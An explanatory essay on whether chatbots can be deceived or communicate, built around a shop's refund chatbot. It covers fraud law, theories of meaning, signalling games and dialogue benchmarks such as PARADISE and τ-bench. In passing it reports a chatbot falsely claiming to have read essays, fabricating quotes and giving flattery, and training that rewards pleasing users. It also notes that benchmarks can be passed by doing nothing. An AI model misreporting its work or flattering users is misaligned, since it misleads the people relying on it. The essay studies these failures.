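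If Venable and Bloomberg Law are right, the prosecution failed before it reached the question of whether a program can be a victim. The false-claim customer could not use the same defence, because "it arrived broken" was an explicit false statement. The judge acquitted Eisenberg only of wire fraud, and threw out his other two convictions because the prosecution had not shown that the case belonged in that court's district. Bloomberg Law reported at the time that the Justice Department had yet to decide whether to pursue those charges again.

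Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a program's mistake in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using its own program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off new prices. Quoine's platform then automatically closed some other customers' positions by buying the currency ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had entered that price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

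Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken and B2C2 knew it. But programs had made the contracts, and no person on either side knew of them at the time. The majority of the court asked what the programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would pay it, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

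Both the Singapore court and the High Court looked for the relevant state of mind in a person who had set up the system earlier. This approach works best when that person can explain what each part of the program is for. B2C2's program was also deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. Nobody wrote a rule telling the shop's chatbot how to judge a customer's story, and the same message might lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. A court would have to rely on what the shop's managers had meant the chatbot to do.

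### Who the victim is

If the shop told its chatbot to pay customers who reported breakages, and did so because it trusted such reports, the shop is the natural victim of the false claim. A court could reach this conclusion without deciding whether the chatbot believed the customer, so it would not have to choose between Searle and Dennett.

This stretches the traditional definition. When the chatbot paid, nobody at the shop had a false belief about that kettle, because nobody there had thought about it. The managers believed that people who report breakages usually tell the truth, and that belief is true if only a few customers lie. Legal reliance can therefore exist without the particular false belief that philosophers usually require for deception. If a manager later reads in the records that the kettle arrived broken and complains to the supplier, the customer has deceived a person in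 the ordinary sense, though only after getting the money.

If the chatbot would have given the refund without the lie, the lie deceived nobody. The shop has still lost money to a dishonest customer, who may be guilty under the Fraud Act, but the shop's complaint is about theft or its own refund policy.

Whether the customer also deceived the chatbot depends on which account of belief is right. On a behavioural account, the customer may well have done so, but the chatbot still wouldn't be the injured party. When a customer lies to a human shop assistant, the assistant believes the story and the shop loses the money, though the assistant may feel foolish or get into trouble with the manager. A chatbot without sentience can't feel foolish, and the shop still pays for the kettle.

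## Whether an exchange can succeed when only one side has a mind

If the shop's chatbot has no beliefs, nobody can deceive it, but it seems nobody can inform it of anything either. Suppose this time the chatbot handles Ana's return correctly. She writes that she wants to send back her kettle. The chatbot finds order 1047, replies that the shop will refund £35 when the kettle arrives, and gives her a returns label. She posts the kettle, gets her money and keeps her lamp.

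Ana would say the conversation went well. Whether it succeeded as communication depends on what communication requires. Followers of the philosopher Paul Grice think a hearer has to recognise what a speaker intends. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought communication happens when a receiver understands something as an utterance. The philosopher David Lewis studied how signals let people coordinate their actions, which suggests judging an exchange by its results. If the chatbot has no mind, Ana's exchange fails by Grice's standard, seems to be only half communication by Luhmann's, and succeeds if coordination is enough.

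### Recognising what a speaker intends

According to Grice, a speaker who means something intends to produce an effect in a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Ana might leave a catalogue open at the kettles, hoping her brother will think of buying her one. This could work even if he assumes the catalogue fell open by chance. If she asks him for a kettle instead, her plan depends on his recognising what she wants.

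Kent Bach and Robert Harnish hold that a communicative intention succeeds when the hearer recognises it, whether or not the hearer then believes the speaker or complies. If a human shop assistant understands Ana's request but refuses it because she is a day late, Ana has still communicated successfully.

Other philosophers, including Peter Pagin, compare the speaker's thought with the hearer's. The two need not be identical. Ana may think of the kettle as the noisy thing in her kitchen, while the assistant thinks of it as order 1047. Heck holds that the two ways of thinking need only be suitably related. But thinking of the same object isn't enough, as an example from Brian Loar shows. Two people have been discussing a man they see on the train every morning, and don't realise that he is also the man on the television in front of them. One says "He's a stockbroker", meaning the man on the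 screen, and the other takes her to mean the man on the train. The listener has misunderstood, even though both are thinking of the same man.

By either standard, Ana's exchange fails in both directions if the chatbot has no mind. She intended it to recognise that she wanted to return the kettle, but it couldn't recognise anything. She understood the English in its reply, but the chatbot had no intention for her to recognise and no thought for hers to match.

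Interpretationists allow intentions without experience, so a chatbot's lack of sentience does not establish that it has no intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give separate reasons to doubt that chatbots have intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that score well on a reward model, which estimates how much human raters would like a given text. The reward model scores texts rather than the propositions they express, so it might favour agreeing with a customer whatever the customer has said. People who form an intention also commit to it and stop considering some alternatives, and it is unclear whether chatbots do anything similar. Grice further requires that the chatbot aim to change the customer's mind through the customer's recognition of that aim.

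An interpretationist could reply that these are facts about how chatbots work, and that behaviour is what matters. If Ana wrote that she couldn't find the label, the chatbot would probably explain again in different words, as a speaker who wanted her to understand would. So the claim that the exchange fails in both directions depends on either rejecting interpretationism or finding that the chatbot's behaviour is too erratic to interpret.

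A follower of Grice can still explain why the exchange was useful, for example by treating the shop as the speaker. A bank communicates with its customers through form letters that no employee reads before they go out, and Stone and Stojnić mention philosophers who think older text-generating systems can speak for the people who build and run them. But the designers of a form letter choose its sentences and decide what goes in the blanks, whereas nobody at the shop chose the words "your kettle" or decided what they would refer to. The managers intended customers to get correct information, which is not quite the same as intending to tell Ana about her £35.

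Another option is to limit the theory to some kinds of communication. Kotatko (2000) argues in *Mutual Beliefs and Communicative Success* that a match between intention and interpretation cannot be the standard for every kind. A follower of Grice who agrees could say that Ana's exchange succeeded in some other way, but would then have to explain what that success consists of.

### The octopus test

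Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. For example, e might be "I'd like to send it back", and i might be Ana's intent that the shop take back her kettle. A system trained only on text receives many examples of e but never the i that goes with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related.

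They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

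The octopus does well at small talk, where a coherent reply is usually enough. Then A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent after similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she assumes that somebody meant something by it and supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. She asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no useful answer.

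Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give much more sensible advice about bears. They are also trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, and usually on people's judgements of their replies, so they are not in quite the same position as the octopus. Unlike the octopus, the shop's chatbot can also change what happens to a real kettle.

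The improvement does not refute the argument about meaning, because Bender and Koller could say that the reply has no meaning of its own and that Ana, like A, supplies it. Their critics have therefore focused on whether the words could have a meaning that Ana doesn't supply.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. All he knows about the mathematician Peano comes from a one-sentence article that wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants' trail isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is about Peano and is false, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

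The message is about Peano because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. This idea comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam noted that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet someone who points to an elm and calls it a beech has made a mistake. The word "beech" still refers to beeches when that person uses it, because of the word's history and because ordinary speakers defer to experts.

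A language model's training text has a history of this kind too. If Luke can refer to Peano without having met him or knowing anything true about his work, the chatbot's word "kettle" may refer to kettles even though the chatbot has no experience with them. The number 1047 was not in the training text, but it has a short history too. The shop's database assigned it to Ana's kettle, and the software copied it into the chatbot's context.

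Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. Its normal-looking conversation is some evidence that it does. But membership might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others use them, and some philosophers may think that intending anything requires consciousness. Mandelkern and Linzen don't settle whether a chatbot without sentience could have even this implicit intention, but they warn against setting a higher standard for language models than for children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

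*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* describes a way text can have meaning even if the system producing it has no intentions. A program that picks single words at random from English books would produce meaningful words, but if they happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be an accident, like letters formed in sand by the wind. A program that takes real sentences and swaps the names could produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. On this view, a language model's sentences can similarly inherit meaning if its training makes it reliably produce text that English speakers can understand.

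These replies conflict with Bender and Koller less than they seem to, because Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn what words mean, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words refer to anything. The octopus might send a message that was about coconuts without understanding it.

### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić argue that words don't need a speaker's intentions to have meaning, even when people use them. In one of their examples, a doctor wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medicine at six. He looks at his watch, points to Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, at four. A nurse who gives Jane the medicine at seven has followed his instruction, although he intended a different patient and a different time.

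In another example, a speaker means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. In a trivia contest, this would be a wrong answer rather than a meaningless noise. The word "rats" still meant rats, even though the speaker didn't intend to use it.

A follower of Grice can reply that both speakers intended to communicate something, but their words didn't match what they intended. Perhaps words can differ from a speaker's intention on one occasion only because speakers usually intend what their words mean. If so, a chatbot that never intends anything is a different case.

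Stone and Stojnić respond by explaining how a speaker comes to say one word rather than another. "Racket" can mean a noise or a thing for hitting tennis balls, and they treat these as two words with different histories. When a person speaks, largely automatic processes select one of the two from a mental store, sometimes wrongly. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that language models also learn to separate such words and select between them. Once a system has selected a word, the conventions of the language determine what the word means. They compare this with a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

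Pronouns are harder to explain this way. If the chatbot writes "It will arrive on Friday", something has to determine whether "it" refers to the lamp or the kettle. Many philosophers would say that the speaker's intention does, but Stone and Stojnić think that linguistic rules are enough. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to find this odd, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though it would make sense for Bush to worship Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić infer that a rule makes "her" refer to Reagan whatever the speaker intended. Their view is a minority one, and their argument that a chatbot's pronouns can refer depends on it. The argument for a phrase such as "order 1047" does not.

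They also have a practical reason for thinking chatbot output is meaningful. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had never written. If those replies had no meaning, they could not have been false, and it would be harder to say what was wrong with them.

Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They want theories of mind and meaning to stop treating humans as the standard, since other minds may have different strengths and even thoughts that people cannot have. They also reject the argument that a language model is "just" a text predictor. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed cotton and linen, but it doesn't follow that it is just cloth and has no value.

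Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be, or where Grice's account of them goes wrong. If Cappelen and Dever are right, Ana's exchange may succeed by Grice's standard, but only because the chatbot also has a mind. Their view therefore doesn't show whether an exchange can succeed when only one side has a mind. Stone and Stojnić leave open the possibility that only Ana has one. On their view, she learned about her refund by reading a meaningful and true sentence. But success by Grice's standard also requires someone to have meant something by that sentence.

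### Communication from the receiver's side

Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, explains that for Luhmann, communication combines information, an utterance and understanding. It happens when someone realises that someone else has said something. A speech that nobody hears is not communication, but communication does take place when a man waves away a fly and a neighbour thinks he is saying goodbye, even though the man didn't intend that.

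Luhmann distinguished communication from learning by observation. People learn the time from a watch, but they don't ask what the watch intended or get angry with it for being late. A geologist likewise learns from rocks without the rocks communicating. Communication begins when the geologist writes an article about them and somebody reads it.

In ordinary communication, each side can respond in various ways and chooses based partly on what the other might do. Sociologists call this double contingency. Esposito asks whether an algorithm can provide something equivalent. A child who talks to a robotic toy mostly gets back her own ideas in a new form. A search engine, by contrast, ranks pages using links that other people have made, so its user encounters choices that neither the user nor the programmers made. Esposito calls this kind of exchange *artificial communication*, in which people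 communicate with something others have built, but not with its builders. In the later book *Artificial Communication*, Esposito argues that comparing algorithms to human intelligence is misleading.

The chatbot's reply to Ana fits this account well. She took it as a reply to her request, understood that the shop would refund £35, and could have received a different answer. Nothing in the chatbot has to match her thoughts, because on Luhmann's account even two people's thoughts are not part of their communication. But Esposito leaves open whether exchanges with algorithms in general count as communication or need another concept.

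Ana's own message is a harder case because a machine received it. Esposito writes that communication "requires participants who think", even though it doesn't consist of their thoughts. If the chatbot understands nothing, nobody understood Ana's request, and her half of the exchange was not communication. It might become communication later if an employee read the record.

Someone sympathetic to Luhmann could try to avoid this result by arguing that Ana's request became part of a communication when she connected it with the chatbot's reply. People usually judge whether others have understood them by what the others do next. Ana took the returns label as a sign that the chatbot had understood her, and she carried on. But this makes the chatbot's understanding something that Ana attributes to it, and she could do the same if the reply were wrong and she hadn't noticed.

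Luhmann's account also doesn't distinguish good exchanges from bad ones. The neighbour misunderstood the man with the fly, but they still communicated. Likewise, the chatbot's earlier reply, with the kettle's price and the lamp's date, was as much a communication as the correct one. The account can help decide whether Ana and the chatbot communicated at all, but judging whether they communicated well requires another standard.

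In *An expectation based view of human communication*, Hernández Conde proposes that the success of an exchange depends on its outcome, given what the speaker expected and how the hearer publicly responded, rather than on mutual understanding. Ana expected the chatbot to arrange a return for her kettle, and it did, so her request seems to have succeeded even if nobody understood it.

### Success as coordination

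Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives a precise account of how signals help people coordinate. In his signalling game, a sender knows which of several situations holds, but only a receiver can act. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver sees it and chooses an act, and both benefit if the act suits the situation. In one of Lewis's examples, a sexton in Boston would hang one lantern in a church tower if British troops were coming by land and two if they were coming by sea. The signals would have worked equally well with the numbers reversed, as long as both sides used the same code.

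Suppose the shop has a returns machine with two unlabelled buttons, one red and one blue. Half the customers want to return a lamp and the other half a kettle. The machine can open either kind of return, and an attempt succeeds if the machine opens the right one. The table shows some of the possible combinations.

| What customers press | What the machine opens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red for a lamp, blue for a kettle | A lamp return for red, a kettle return for blue | 100% |
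| Red for a lamp, blue for a kettle | A kettle return for red, a lamp return for blue | 0% |
| Red for both | A lamp return for red, a kettle return for blue | 50% |
| Red for a lamp, blue for a kettle | A lamp return for both | 50% |

In the first row, customers and machine share a perfect convention, so the expected success rate is

½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

In the third row, the red button carries no information. The machine always opens a lamp return, which is right for half the customers, so the rate is

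½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Customers can use the buttons in four ways and the machine can respond in four ways, which makes 16 combinations. Two of them always succeed, two always fail and the other 12 succeed half the time.

Lewis thought people follow conventions because they expect others to follow them. If such expectations are necessary, a machine without them cannot take part. But Skyrms showed that much simpler learners can also arrive at conventions.

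Suppose neither side has any expectations, and each chooses by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for lamps and one for kettles, each with a red ball and a blue ball. The receiver has one urn for each button, each with a ball marked "lamp" and a ball marked "kettle". Each side puts back the ball it draws, and only after a success adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

Say that the first customer has a kettle, the sender draws blue, and the receiver draws "kettle" from the blue urn. That is a success, so the kettle urn now has two blue balls out of three, and the blue urn has two "kettle" balls out of three. The chance of success with the next kettle has risen from 50% to

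⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½ = 11/18 ≈ 61%.

The chance of success with a lamp has fallen to about 42%, because the blue button now favours kettles, and the average over both is only about 51%. But these small advantages build up. Skyrms and colleagues proved that with two equally likely situations, two signals and two acts, the process is certain to approach a perfect convention in the long run. With more situations, or situations that are not equally likely, it can settle on signals that are only partly informative.

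The urns don't intend anything or recognise anyone's intentions. If coordinated action is enough for success, an exchange can succeed when neither side has a mind, and so it can also succeed when only Ana has one. Her message led the chatbot to open the right return, and its reply led her to post the right parcel. The chatbot learned English from text in which people had already established conventions for words like "kettle", rather than from scratch with her.

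The game assumes that both sides benefit from the same acts. In the urn example, a "benefit" is only something that makes a choice more likely next time, so the receiver doesn't have to enjoy it. A chatbot's training can work in a broadly similar way, by making replies that raters like more likely. But the raters are not Ana, and a chatbot may learn to please people rather than help them. Stone and Stojnić describe how ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "stunning" without having retrieved it. If raters reward flattery, training can make a chatbot very good at giving users flattery they don't want.

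Whether the exchange succeeds in the false-claim case also depends on whose benefit counts. The customer wanted a refund and the chatbot paid it, so the two coordinated perfectly if only the customer's benefit and the chatbot's training count. If the chatbot acts for the shop, the shop's loss counts too. The interests of the two sides then conflict, so the exchange is not a success in Lewis's sense.

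### Conversations without fixed payoffs

A serious objection is that a signalling game lists the situations, the acts and their payoffs in advance, while open conversation does not. Ana might ask the chatbot whether to return the kettle or learn to live with the noise. She may not know what she wants until they have discussed it, and the discussion may change her preference. She can also write a sentence nobody has written before, whereas the buttons in the game have only two fixed meanings.

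Defenders of the coordination model can reply that it needn't describe a whole conversation. A long conversation often contains short stretches with a clear purpose, such as identifying the right order or getting an address. The words people use in open discussion can get their meanings from many earlier exchanges in which it mattered whether someone fetched a lamp or a kettle. New sentences combine these words in familiar ways, although explaining how takes more than Lewis's simplest game. Payoffs can also change during a conversation. Once Ana decides to return the kettle, there is a right order for the chatbot to find, even if there wasn't one a minute earlier.

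This reply is convincing for Ana's return, where a wrong parcel or a missing refund would show that something had failed. It is less convincing for conversation that has no further purpose. Bender and Koller's octopus was good at the islanders' evening chat, which was mainly for company. Someone might count A's pleasant hour as the payoff, but A thought she was keeping B company too, and the cable to B was dead, so her messages never arrived. Whether the evening succeeded depends on whether A wanted pleasant messages or wanted to talk to B. A signalling game cannot settle that, because it takes what the players want as given.

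## How success is measured by repair, shared ground and finished tasks

A conversation needs more than the user's enjoyment to succeed, as ELIZA shows. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) reports that the program seemed to many of its users to understand them and give thoughtful answers, as a competent psychiatrist would. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that these answers came from a simple procedure. Key words in the user's sentence triggered rules for taking the sentence apart, and the program built its reply from the pieces or used a stock phrase.

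The role of psychiatrist helped to hide this. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Weizenbaum chose it because he needed a setting where ignorance would not destroy the illusion of understanding. If a psychiatrist says "tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco", the patient assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Ana wants her £35 back, so a shop assistant who answered her with "Tell me about your kettle" could not hide their ignorance for long.

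A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a conversation went well in any other respect. It can show that she got what she wanted, as someone who typed to ELIZA to talk about her troubles may have done, but she might have been just as satisfied whether or not the program understood her. Weizenbaum wrote that the aim so far had been for ELIZA to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a program people could really communicate with would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that they could correct them. This fits the argument of *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that he built ELIZA as a platform for studying communication between people and machines, not as a chatbot.

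### Repair and shared ground

In 1977, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks, who studied recordings of everyday talk, described how speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, which they called *repair*. They distinguished the person who points out the trouble from the person who fixes it. If Ana says "I want to return the lamp, sorry, the kettle", she does both. If a human assistant asks "The what?" and she repeats "The kettle", the assistant has pointed out the trouble and she has fixed it. The researchers found that speakers usually get the first chance to correct themselves, and that listeners tend to wait until they have had it.

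Ana can also repair a misunderstanding after she sees the reply, by writing "No, I meant the kettle". This works only if the reply shows her how the chatbot interpreted her request.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described a broader process in 1991, which they called *grounding*. People in a conversation try to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes, and what counts as enough depends on the stakes. A nod is enough when Ana complains to a friend about "that noisy thing", but when she cancels an order, she may want to hear the number read back. People also try to keep their joint effort low, and a typed message takes more effort than a nod.

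On Clark and Brennan's account, grounding ends when both sides believe that they have understood each other. A chatbot without beliefs can't complete grounding, for the same reason that Ana's request fails by Grice's standard. But much of the account still applies. Ana needs evidence that the chatbot will act on the right order, and the shop can design the chatbot to provide it. "Order 1047, kettle, £35" is good evidence, because a chatbot that had selected the lamp would probably have printed something else. It might still have printed "I understand!", so that message is poor evidence. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found that language models produce too many acknowledgements of this sort, which give users a false sense that the model has understood.

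### A photocopier that could not see its users

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied what happens when a machine can detect almost no signs of trouble. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she describes filming pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. The system treated them as following a particular plan and tracked their progress through the buttons they pressed and the covers they opened. Her transcripts separate the actions the machine could detect from everything else. The machine could not detect most of what would have shown a bystander that the users were lost, such as their talk and their pointing at the wrong part.

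Sometimes users thought something had gone wrong when nothing had. Other times they made a mistake that happened to produce an input the machine was programmed to accept, so it moved on to the next instruction, and they took this as a sign that they were doing well.

A modern chatbot handles language far better than that photocopier, but it has a similar limitation. It receives Ana's messages but can't see her frown at the delivery date. If she stops typing, she may be satisfied or she may have given up. Shaikh and colleagues looked for signs that users had given up in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models. Among users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by restating or correcting a request from a session in the previous half hour. Someone who read only the earlier session might have thought the user was satisfied.

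### Trouble that the system does not notice

Engineers who build spoken dialogue systems distinguish two ways a system can fail to understand a user. In a *non-understanding*, the system reaches no interpretation of what the user said, as when a phone menu answers "Sorry, I didn't catch that." In a *misunderstanding*, it reaches a wrong interpretation and acts on it, as when a caller says "building" and the menu connects him to billing.

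Non-understandings are annoying, but the software can easily detect them because it has no result to act on. It can then ask the caller to repeat the request. In a misunderstanding, the software has a result and processes it as usual, so often only the user can notice the mistake.

The two-orders case is a misunderstanding because the chatbot cancelled a specific order, number 1041, without any sign of difficulty. Asking for help only when unsure would not have caught the mistake, since a merged record doesn't necessarily make a system unsure. Ana had a chance to notice because the reply included a date that didn't fit. If the chatbot had written "All done! Your refund is on its way", she might have found out only on Friday, when no lamp arrived.

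Systems usually guard against mishearing by asking for confirmation. *PARADISE*, a 1997 paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues, describes two train information systems that did this in different ways. In its example, a caller wanted to travel from Torino to Milano. One system asked him to confirm, yes or no, that he wanted to go from Trento to Milano. The other included what it had heard in its next question, asking what time he wanted to leave Merano. Both had misheard, and both gave him a chance to object. The system with the explicit questions completed more transactions, but its conversations were about twice as long.

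A confirmation helps only if it includes the detail that is wrong. Ana would have said yes to "Shall I go ahead with your return?" and no to "Cancel order 1041, lamp, £60?" Having ordinary software fill in those details from the database would also be safer, because a model that has merged the two records may describe order 1041 as the kettle when it asks her to confirm.

### How often chatbots ask

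Shaikh and colleagues compared WildChat and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. They used a language model to label each turn, after checking its labels against their own on a small sample. The chatbots clarified something in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude from this that language models clarify too rarely.

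Even the human assistants in MultiWOZ asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so the chatbots' low rate doesn't by itself show that they asked too little. How often users had to restate or correct a request is better evidence. They did so in as much as 23% of their turns with chatbots, and at most 7% with human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening turns dealt with a misunderstanding, but after one such turn the chance that the next would do so was 30%. The comparison with human assistants is rough because the datasets contain somewhat different tasks, and the models are now old.

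The chatbots often covered several possibilities at once instead of asking. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. This can be an easy substitute for a question when the user wants a recipe, since she can be given three and ignore the two she doesn't like. It doesn't work for cancellations, since the chatbot can't cancel both of Ana's orders and let her choose.

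*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked a question when an instruction was ambiguous. When they did ask, it was mostly after acting, to check that they had done the right thing. Their questions were largely about the task, not about ambiguous wording. Language models trained to reason at length before answering asked more questions than other models. Acting first is sensible if the action is easy to undo, so a shop could let its chatbot open a return without asking but require it to ask before cancelling an order for the last lamp in stock.

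The benchmark CAR-bench tests whether an in-car assistant asks for clarification when it should. Some of its tasks contain an ambiguity that the assistant should resolve by itself if it can, and ask the driver about only if it can't (*TRACE*, 2026). In the organisers' baseline results for 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of ordinary tasks on all three attempts, but only 46% of ambiguous ones. GPT-5 solved 66% and 36%. By September 2026, *Policy as Code* (2026) had reported 88% on a public set of ambiguous tasks, using a model inside purpose-built software. The sets of tasks differ, but the result suggests that whether an assistant asks at the right time depends partly on the software around the model.

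Assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, and this has a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. Everyone received one good answer and two that broke a stated requirement. In the smart-lock task, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install it herself. A faulty answer might respect her preference but miss the deadline.

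People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time examining its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. Yet 143 of the 180 participants had reported always or often comparing options and checking details when they use AI.

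Zheng and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the more personal answers that followed, because the same people received both. Either way, this kind of grounding can make a misunderstanding harder to catch. If the chatbot asked Ana whether she wanted a refund or a replacement, she might feel understood and not notice that it was about to cancel the lamp.

### PARADISE and the weight of a correction

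Walker and colleagues wanted a single score that would reward a dialogue system for completing its task and penalise it for wasting people's time. Their method, PARADISE, begins with a list of the facts the two sides must exchange. For a train enquiry, these are the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. After each conversation, the evaluator compares the values the system and user ended up with against the correct ones.

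Some of these values could be right by luck, so PARADISE measures success with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed agreement with the correct values, and P(E) is the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose that a shop's customers want a refund, a replacement, a repair or a cancellation equally often. Chance agreement is then 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If the chatbot records the right request 90% of the time, then

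κ = (0.90 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87.

If customers made only two kinds of request, equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5 and the same 90% would give a kappa of only 0.80.

PARADISE then subtracts the costs of the conversation, such as its length and the number of turns spent on repair:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is a cost. N expresses a measure as the number of standard deviations above or below its average, which puts turns and kappa on the same scale. To set the weights α and wᵢ, the evaluator collects users' satisfaction ratings for a sample of conversations and calculates which weights predict them best. A misunderstanding adds to the costs if the user corrects it and lowers kappa if nobody does.

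Walker and colleagues illustrate this with made-up data from 16 users of two systems. System A had an average kappa of 0.83 and needed 27 repair turns per conversation. System B had a kappa of only 0.66 but needed about 10. The ratings gave kappa a weight of 0.40 and repair a weight of 0.78, so A scored −0.44 and B scored 0.44. B came out ahead although it got more wrong, because these imaginary users disliked corrections more than they valued success. (With so few users, the difference was not quite statistically significant.)

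Ratings of real systems may not follow this pattern. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that in one application of PARADISE, only task success and the number of repetitions were significant factors. It also says that PARADISE can predict ratings but can't distinguish between groups of users.

PARADISE is better than a satisfaction survey because it checks the facts separately. But its weights come from satisfaction ratings, so the facts count only as far as they affect those ratings. A customer who doesn't yet know that the shop has sent the wrong order can't mark the conversation down for it. The shop's losses don't count either, unless they annoy the customer. Walker and colleagues describe usability as one possible external standard, so an operator could fit the weights to its own measure of success, such as the cost of putting mistakes right.

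### τ-bench and the final state of the database

Chatbots can now change a shop's records, so researchers can also judge an exchange by what changed rather than by its tone. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test that works this way. One language model plays a customer, and another plays a customer service agent with a written policy and tools for changing a database. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. The model playing her is also told that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

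At the end, software checks only whether the database matches the one correct result and whether the agent's replies contained the necessary information, in this case two amounts of money. The two-orders case would fail because the lamp's record would have changed instead of the kettle's. A correct refusal can pass, as when an airline agent declines to change a ticket because the policy forbids it.

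Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may reach the correct final state while breaking the rules, for instance by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit agreement. The check can also count inaction as a correct refusal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that immediately stops passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. The check can therefore give the same score to a refusal with a reason and to no reply, though a customer would not consider them the same treatment.

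A shop also needs its chatbot to get a routine request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark then averages over tasks. Suppose that the chatbot handles Ana's return correctly in 6 of 8 attempts. For a single attempt, pass^1 is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. For four in a row,

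pass^4 = C(6, 4) ÷ C(8, 4) = 15 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.21.

Of the 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, only 15 (about 0.21) contain no failure. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but that method tends to overstate reliability when the 0.75 is estimated from a few attempts.

People who test programming models often use a different measure called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, pass@4 is 1, because any four of them must include a success. This is the right measure for a programmer who can throw away three bad drafts, but not for Ana, who can't undo bad cancellations that way.

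Systems with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. *Policy as Code* compares two entries to a CAR-bench competition, each of which succeeded in 57 of 90 attempts. One solved 60% of its tasks on all three attempts and 67% at least once. The other was less consistent, solving 50% on all three attempts but 77% at least once.

### Scores in 2026

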